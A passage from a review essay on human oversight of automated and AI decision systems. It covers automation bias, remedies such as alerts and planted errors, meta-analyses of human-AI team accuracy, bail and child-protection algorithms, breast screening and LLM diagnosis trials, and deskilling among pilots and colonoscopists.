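| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the software's suggestions are correct, the three groups of radiologists perform almost identically. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would conclude that experience made no difference.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu respond to findings like these by arguing that bad information misleads people whatever its source. For example, a doctor may also follow a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. The trial in Pakistan can't rule out this explanation, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, and no group worked without advice.

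An earlier experiment supports the reply. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 doctors chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. They told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate in both cases. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI system, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

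So at least some of what researchers call automation bias is a general readiness to believe a plausible answer. Hospitals still have reason to worry about it, because a faulty model can repeat the same mistake to every doctor who uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few who ask. But warning doctors about machines in particular will not help much if they would have believed the same answer from anyone.

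### Remedies that researchers have tried

The remedy designers of aids recommend most often is to have people answer before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, others had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that simply displayed the advice with an explanation. People still followed some wrong advice, and they liked the most effective designs least.

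Another remedy is to give people more information about the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language models from other families. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

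Qazi and colleagues call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also provides a second opinion from three more models. It shows doctors which recommendation to doubt, which a general warning can't do. The trial doesn't separate the effects of the two cues. The light would be least useful when all the models make the same error, and it might then make doctors more confident in a wrong answer.

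Alarms work on a similar principle, and their weakness is false alarms. Suppose a system fails in one of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm detects 95 percent of the failures but also goes off in 5 percent of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, the alarm will go off for 95 of the 100 failures and for about 5,000 normal cases, so fewer than 2 percent of the alarms are real. Anyone who checks each one will soon learn that checking is nearly always a waste of time. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably justified, which makes it easy for doctors to override an important alert too.

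For drivers, NTSB want alerts that add up repeated short glances away from the road and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already requires alerts that add up glances for its top ratings. NTSB think designing the car to keep drivers involved is a stronger approach. Some cars share the steering with the driver and keep to the lane less precisely, and research cited by NTSB found that their drivers paid more attention. These drivers could feel that the automation was imperfect, much as Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously. This works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

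Planted errors can measure attention and help to maintain it. Airports have long inserted fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see, and told the screeners whether they had spotted them. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who oversee agents, with a break, a change of task or retraining for anyone who misses too many. This fits the older experiments, because planted errors make targets less rare and give people the feedback that sustained the attention of Mackworth's observers. But more frequent targets also tend to make people report more things that aren't there, so an office that planted errors would have to count wrongly rejected proposals too.

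Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, and whether they take longer when the agent's work is more complex. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Tracking can also make the data unreliable, because an officer who knows that the office measures reading time can leave a file open without reading it.

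Feedback may be the easiest remedy, but many oversight jobs lack it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A new filter let them choose which conversations to focus on, and they enjoyed sharing examples with one another, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a missing connection between an overseer's comments and what the system does next. They studied the tutors' experience of the job, not how many errors they caught, so we don't yet know whether discouraged tutors also miss more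 errors.

### Catches that leave no trace

Successful corrections mostly go unrecorded, unlike crashes and wrongful refusals. When a driver sees a stopped car that the automation has missed and steers around it in good time, there is no accident to investigate. Ford's camera module stored data only if the airbags' crash sensor triggered, the driver slowed suddenly or the emergency brakes came on, so it would have no record of a calm correction. Evidence from accidents therefore makes supervisors look worse at catching errors than they are.

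Some failures also go unrecorded. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post about it on an internet forum. The NTSB concludes that the federal database of such crashes probably doesn't include all of them, and wants cars to notify manufacturers of crashes automatically and record what the automation was doing. Without complete counts of catches and failures, nobody can calculate a catch rate for drivers on real roads.

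An office could estimate its own rate with a modest audit. Suppose that over a year, officers correct 40 wrong refusals proposed by the software and accept another 2,000 refusals. Independent reviewers, who don't know what the software or the officers decided, rework a random 200 of those accepted refusals and find 6 to be wrong. That suggests about 60 wrong refusals among the 2,000, so the catch rate is

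40 / (40 + 60) = 40 percent.

With a sample of 200, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 128, which puts the catch rate between 24 and 65 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range, and planted errors could serve as a second check. The office should also record how serious each error was, because catching 40 spelling mistakes in letters wouldn't make up for missing 60 errors that each left a family without money.

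Such an audit measures one role at a time. To compare the roles, an office would have to randomly assign trained officers to the automatic, approval and assisted designs and run the same claims, with the same software errors, through each. A fourth group with no software would show how many of those claims officers get wrong unaided, the comparison needed to address Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. The test should last months, at a normal workload, because an officer's performance on the first fifty claims is a poor guide to performance on the next five thousand.

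## Is the combined result better than either alone?

A person can catch many of a machine's errors and still make the results worse by overriding its correct decisions. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. An officer who reviews them all corrects 30 of those 50 but also changes 40 decisions that were right. The officer's catch rate is 60 percent, far higher than that of the testers who approved an agent's commands, but the office now sends out 60 wrong decisions instead of 50.

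Claimants care about the total number of wrong decisions. Officers can lower that total even if they catch only a modest share of the system's errors, as long as they rarely change a right answer. If they often change right answers, they can raise the total despite an excellent catch rate.

### Two baselines

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and also sorted photographs of birds. Both tasks used the same screen layout, and the AI's advice was equally accurate in each.

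| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel reviews are a case of augmentation without synergy. If a travel website wants a person to judge every review, it should give that person the AI, because accuracy rises from 55 to 69 percent. But if the website can let the software decide, giving a person the final say lowers accuracy by 4 points, which means 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 reviews. Augmentation is therefore a reason to give people an aid, but not a reason to prefer a human final say to the machine alone, because the measure doesn't include the machine's own score.

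The website may still want a person to decide, perhaps because it thinks people accused of writing fake reviews deserve a hearing. It would then at least know how much accuracy it was giving up. With the birds there is no such loss, since the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own answer.

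### The average over hundreds of experiments

Most experiments have had results more like those for the hotel reviews than those for the birds. *AutoAnalysis*, the newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers people working with generative AI. AI agents update it by searching for new experiments, deciding which ones qualify and extracting the results. The October 2026 run combined 1,955 effect sizes (each a measured difference between two ways of doing a task) from 420 papers.

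People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

The g stands for Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Researchers also make a small correction for small samples. If people working alone average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 65. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. On the same test, a g of −0.35 would mean that people with AI score 3.5 points lower than whichever does better alone, the people or the AI.

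The older meta-analysis, from 2024, found much the same thing. Its 370 effect sizes came mostly from systems that classify or predict rather than generate text, and they showed a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the person and the AI. Hardly any papers appear in both collections, so the pattern has held across a change of technology. The 2024 results also depended heavily on who was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI where the AI outperformed people. This weakens the case for giving people the final say as machines improve, because the AI will be better alone on more and more tasks.

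For a designer, the most useful finding in the 2026 analysis is that experiments in which the person and the AI did different parts of the task showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, too few to draw a conclusion. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. The experiments they compared differed in many ways, and the results may have been better because researchers chose to divide tasks that already suited teamwork. The analysis also tested several characteristics, and doing so will sometimes produce a p of 0.031 by chance.

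The average loss is a poor forecast for any particular office, because more than 90 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that small experiments with disappointing outcomes may have gone unpublished. An AI model extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The extracted data agreed well with a separate AI agent's results, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

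The comparison with the better party is also demanding, because it assumes that somebody knows in advance whether the person or the machine is better, and an office that has never tested its software doesn't know that.

### Judges and risk scores

Participants in these experiments usually face no consequences for a wrong answer. The best evidence on professionals who override a machine in real decisions comes from bail courts, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm calculated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain,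 or 18 percent overall.

Nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers couldn't check the overrides one by one. Instead they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. This removes the effect of leniency, so a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, gets the same result as the algorithm.

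Some of those 80 would be people the judge had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, and different judges therefore see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how such people behave when free. Where no judge released everyone below a given score, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if one had.

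On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, but they seem to have made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for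 a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its best judges and let only them override. The study is also a weak test of hearings, because judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

Public pressure doesn't seem to help. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election followed the algorithm's recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges had not become better at knowing when to disagree with the algorithm.

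*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) suggests the opposite, based on about 1,900 bail cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of the cases. Seeing it didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

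The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. In cases where the judge didn't see its advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail about 37 percent of the time, while the judge imposed it 25 percent of the time. A harsher cut-off produces more false alarms even if the algorithm ranks defendants by risk very well. Some of its poor showing may therefore come from the choice of cut-off, which depends on values as much as prediction. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin trial also tested only one judge, who may have been one of the better ones.

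The recommendation also had little effect on the Wisconsin judge's decisions. They differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 25 percent when the judge had. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions only 7 percent of the time after seeing an algorithm's advice. When advice changes so few decisions, it can't make the results much better or worse.

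Outside the courts, the evidence on overrides is mostly discouraging. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. In a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, many doctors who departed from the treatment guidelines did no better than chance.

### Child protection

Child-protection workers have done better. When somebody reports a child at risk, these workers decide within minutes whether to send an investigator, and several US agencies give them a risk score from 1 to 20. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault fed wrong data into the scoring model for a time, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had followed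 the faulty ones.

The workers had followed the wrong scores only in part. The system marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers sent 66 percent of all cases marked this way for investigation, but 57 percent of those that the fault had marked wrongly. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest, which suggests that the workers had spotted real trouble.

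These workers could still look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived, and both facts probably matter a good deal. The study shows that people can resist miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't compare the workers' total error with that of correctly calculated scores, so the study doesn't show that people do better than the tool when it works.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) came closer to that comparison with a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For a random half of families, they could also see an algorithm's score, which predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. When teams could see the score, the children later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no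 more families than before.

Teams with the score investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it, so they didn't achieve this by obeying the score. Their notes suggest that they no longer had to piece together a family's history and had more time to consider what had changed recently. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty.

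The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation after some reports, regardless of the family's history, and forbids one after others. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the best that the algorithm could have done. They assumed it would have chosen the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. Where the algorithm would have made the same choice as the teams, the outcome was already known. For children whom only the teams chose, Grimon and Mills assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that not investigating would have led to no more harm. For children whom only the algorithm would have chosen, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

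Even with these generous assumptions, the teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone over the realistic range. The difference was small enough to be chance, though, so the evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than Grimon and Mills's "likely outperformed". They needed fewer assumptions to estimate who would have been investigated. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them.

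The teams had an advantage by design because the algorithm had data on the family's history but not on the new allegation, which the teams had just heard. Software that could read the call notes might reduce that advantage.

### Breast screening

The strongest trial of people working with AI comes from breast screening, and it tested a way of dividing the work. In Sweden's standard programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the standard programme or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group went to a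 single reader. The software also helped the radiologists as they read.

Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent with two radiologists. The rest were interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of these, a difference that could be due to chance, and false alarms were no more common, as the *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* paper notes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the detection rates at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with two radiologists, or about one more cancer for every 700 women screened. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

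This is an excellent result for the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because no group of women was screened with the AI alone. The software may have been responsible for the result, with the single reader going along with it, or it may have succeeded by directing the radiologists to the right places.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, provides a little evidence. According to the same review, one radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2 percent fewer (somewhere between 7 percent fewer and 4 percent more). So the AI was roughly as good as two radiologists at finding cancer, and a radiologist may have added something to it. But the AI did not work entirely alone. It replaced the first readers, and a conference of radiologists still discussed the mammograms it flagged, according to *AI software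 as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

A system that sends most mammograms to a single reader depends on the low scores being right. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. With the older version, about one in eight of those cancers would have gone to one reader instead of two. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. An upgrade may therefore send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to two readers, without helping much with the ones they miss.

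### Diagnosis with a language model

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared AI as a first and as a second opinion, doctors averaged 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 percent when they answered before seeing it. The AI alone averaged 87 percent.

This is augmentation, with no evidence of synergy. The difference between the model and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, but with 70 doctors and at most six written cases each, the trial could easily have missed a gap of several points in either direction. The 75 percent came from the doctors in the second-opinion group before they consulted the model, so part of that group's gain might come from a second look at the case.

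In the second-opinion group, the researchers had each doctor's answers from before and after using the model, so they could directly count how often it helped or harmed. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Almost all the falls were of one point, while 13 of the rises were of three or four points. The model was especially good at improving doctors' worst answers, which may matter more to patients than raising the average score.

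How doctors worked with the model probably mattered too. In an earlier study with the same cases and scoring scheme, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave doctors an ordinary version of GPT-4. The doctors hardly improved, although the model alone had a median score of 92 percent. Doctors did improve with Everett and colleagues' tool, which added comparisons and critiques. The models in the two studies were about equally good on their own, so the new way of working is the most likely explanation. Only a trial that randomised doctors between the two versions could confirm it.

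### When a person adds accuracy

A person can improve on a machine only by being right in some cases where it is wrong. Suppose a doctor gets 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no diagnoses right and a machine gets 90 percent right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 2 percent of cases, so someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would get 98 percent right. If the doctor is wrong in every case where the machine is wrong, that person would get only 90 percent right, the same as the machine alone.

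When a doctor and a machine make different errors, combining their answers can improve accuracy, but somebody still has to choose between them when they disagree. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 72 percent of cases and they disagree in 26 percent. A person who picks the right answer in 60 percent of the disagreements is right in about 88 percent of all cases, which is worse than the machine alone. At 70 percent, the result is just over 90 percent. Because the machine is right in most of the disagreements, the person has to choose correctly in more than half of them to improve on it.

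One way around this is to leave the choice to a vote. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study led by the institute that pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, from doctors and five AI models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 percent of the individual doctors, but mixed groups of doctors and models did best. When the models failed, a doctor often knew the answer. The researchers put the groups together afterwards on a computer, so nobody saw anyone else's diagnosis and the doctors couldn't copy the models' mistakes, as they might when using an aid.

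That is good evidence that people still have knowledge that the models lack, but weak evidence for the ordinary arrangement, in which one doctor has the final say over one model. A vote among several doctors and several models would cost a clinic far more. The models also date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a doctor has less to correct, and it is not yet known whether doctors would catch the mistakes that remain.

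A person may also know something that the machine doesn't, as the Colorado teams did. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this among college advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of dropping out. The advisers' notes mention family circumstances, money troubles and career plans, none of which were in the software's data. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly aimed using such knowledge, though their statistical test can only rule out expert targeting, not prove it. Students in the programme did graduate more often than others, but Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial to show a significant benefit. Knowing more about a student evidently isn't enough by itself, and the bail judges show how extra facts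 can mislead people who weigh them wrongly.

Feedback could teach people which facts deserve weight and when the machine tends to fail. But participants were told the right answers in only 10 of the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis, according to a re-analysis that Berger and colleagues first posted in December 2025.

| What participants received | g against the better party alone |
|---|---|
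| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 0.12 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 |

The evidence that explanations work better with feedback is thin. The idea is plausible, because people who never learn whether an answer was right can only judge how convincing its explanation sounds. But only the loss for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero, and the gain with feedback rests on just 24 effect sizes. None of the experiments randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do vary it.

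Many jobs also give poor feedback on decisions. A judge who detains somebody never learns whether that was necessary, whereas a radiologist can learn within weeks whether a suspicious mark was cancer.

Conversation with a language model may also improve results. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in a dialogue with a language model. People alone got 55.5 percent right, and GPT-4o alone got 71 percent. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, so they can't simply have been copying it.

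Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice and couldn't reply to it. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain they would have had if they had always known whether to follow the advice. The two experiments used different questions and different people, so dialogue may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a person who can ask "why not the other answer?" can test a machine's reasoning in a way that an officer with an approve button can't.

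### The comparison that is usually missing

Fewer than one in eleven of the effect sizes in the 2026 meta-analysis include a score for the AI alone. Field trials often leave it out too, usually because the law requires a human decision or because nobody wants to leave patients to untested software. Without that score, supporters of a human final say can point to the gain over unaided people, and supporters of automation can reply that the AI might have done even better alone.

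A trial could settle whether the combined result is better for a particular job by comparing the three designs with both unaided work and the machine alone. It would have to hold the rate of refusals or detentions equal, so that a lenient judge didn't look like an inaccurate one. It would also have to find out the truth about every case, whatever the decision.

That last condition is the hardest to meet in a bail court. In principle, the court could toss a coin to choose between the judge and the algorithm whenever they disagreed. This would release half of the defendants whom only the judge wanted to detain and half of those whom only the algorithm wanted to detain. If those released from the first group then got into more trouble than those released from the second, the judge would be the better predictor. Few courts would let a coin decide whether somebody goes to jail, so researchers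 rely instead on chance differences in which judge is on duty.

A benefits office can make this comparison without a coin toss, because reviewers can usually tell afterwards from the rules whether a claimant was entitled to the money. Suppose the software records its own decision on 1,000 claims and officers change 180 of them, the same share that the bail judges overrode. Independent reviewers could rework those 180 claims in about 30 hours, much as in the audit of catch rates. If the officers were right in 110 of them and the software in 70, the officers prevented 40 more errors than they caused. If the numbers were reversed, the officers caused 40 more errors than they prevented.

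## What each role does to human skill

Like the automated plants that Bainbridge described, a benefits office may depend on skills that its staff learned before automation. Comparing accuracy in a single year can't show whether a role maintains those skills.

A role can weaken a person's skill at the task, their knowledge of the current case, or their ability to judge someone else's answer. In the benefits office, these are the ability to work out an entitlement from a file, familiarity with this claimant's file, and the ability to see that a proposed refusal is wrong. A person can have one without the others. An officer back from a year's leave can still assess claims but knows nothing about today's claims, and an editor may spot a bad argument without being able to write a better one.

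| Role | Doing the task | Knowing the present case | Judging another's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup supervisor | Only in takeovers and drills | Only if the person follows what the machine is doing | Continually in theory, but few answers call for a response |
| Final decision-maker | Only if the person works out an answer before ruling | On every case, if the person opens the file | On every case |
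| Person with an aid | On every case, except for the parts the tool takes over | On every case | Whenever the tool offers an answer |

The table shows which skills people can practise in each role, but an officer who signs proposals without reading them practises none of these skills.

An officer with twenty years' experience can lose a skill, while a new recruit may never acquire it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats the recruit's case as the more awkward problem for employers. Researchers can detect a loss in experts by testing the same people before and after they use the machine. For beginners, they need a comparison group that learned without it, because a beginner can improve every month and still end up far less skilled than unaided practice would have made them.

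### Pilots who watch

Airline pilots have supervised autopilots for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to fade without use. The pilots had more trouble with the mental work of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

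Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Supervision may therefore preserve thinking skills if the supervisor actively follows the flight. But weaker skills could also cause the mind-wandering, since a pilot who finds navigation hard may be more inclined to leave it to the computer and think about something else.

Physical skill can also decline without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand using basic instruments. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul fleets at random, so age and other differences may explain part of the gap.

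The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can fly well enough to satisfy an examiner and still be less precise than a colleague who has practised more recently. Some imprecision is tolerable when the pilot takes over on a calm approach in good weather, but it may not be after a failure at high altitude.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots at the controls had to fly by hand. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

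According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the crew never made the manoeuvre that ends a stall. The captain, who had gone to rest, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and also failed to recognise the problem in time.

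The crew had difficulty with all three abilities. They handled the aircraft badly, didn't know what state it was in, and couldn't tell which of its indications to believe. The warning made the indications harder to judge. It stopped when the aircraft flew so slowly that its computers rejected the measurements, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The BEA's findings support a narrower conclusion than the common claim that the accident proves autopilots erode skill. Neither co-pilot had ever trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings at that height, so they had never learned at least some of the skills they lacked. The investigators also faulted the design of the warnings and displays and the crew's teamwork. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar aircraft and kept control. One accident can show how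 a takeover fails, but not how much years of supervising an autopilot added to the chance of failure.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and marks anything suspicious. The software is an aid, so switching it off shows what the doctor can find alone.

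Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres used it on some dates and not on others, so the doctors still did some procedures unaided. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of unaided procedures afterwards. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this drop would be a loss of skill in experts.

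Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found more with the software, but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

| | Poland | Norway |
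|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Procedures | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, including 1,739 with the software |
| Timing of the later unaided test | While doctors still used the software on other days | After removal of the software |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
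| Sample size calculated in advance | No | Yes |

Factors other than lost skill may have lowered the Polish figure. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those done with the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that this increase in workload could explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody reported how long the doctors looked while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison centres that never received the software.

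With the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, though, such software usually raises detection. A change in patients or pace would lower both the aided and unaided rates. A loss of skill might too, but it would have to be large enough to outweigh the software's help.

The Norwegian study is bigger, but it can't rule out a loss that would matter to patients. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from a rate p to a rate q, the usual formula for the number of procedures needed in each phase is

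n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Detecting the change that Pedersen and colleagues planned for, from 30 to 35 percent, requires an n of about 1,370. They reached that number only by combining the experienced and less experienced doctors. For the experienced group alone, the uncertainty range for the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

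The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker still. Three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. That phase also came an average of about 17 months after the first, and doctors who are still learning would normally improve in that time. Ordinary practice could therefore have offset a loss of skill, leaving the result flat.

Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors did their unaided procedures while still using the software on other days, so its effect on them may have been at its strongest and may disappear once they stop using it. In that case, the doctors had got into the habit of looking less carefully, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that viewers' eyes moved less across the picture when the software was on.

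The size of the growths may matter too. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly small growths. The Norwegian measure leaves out anything under 5 mm, so it would not show such a loss. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence so far doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is.

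### Beginners with an AI assistant

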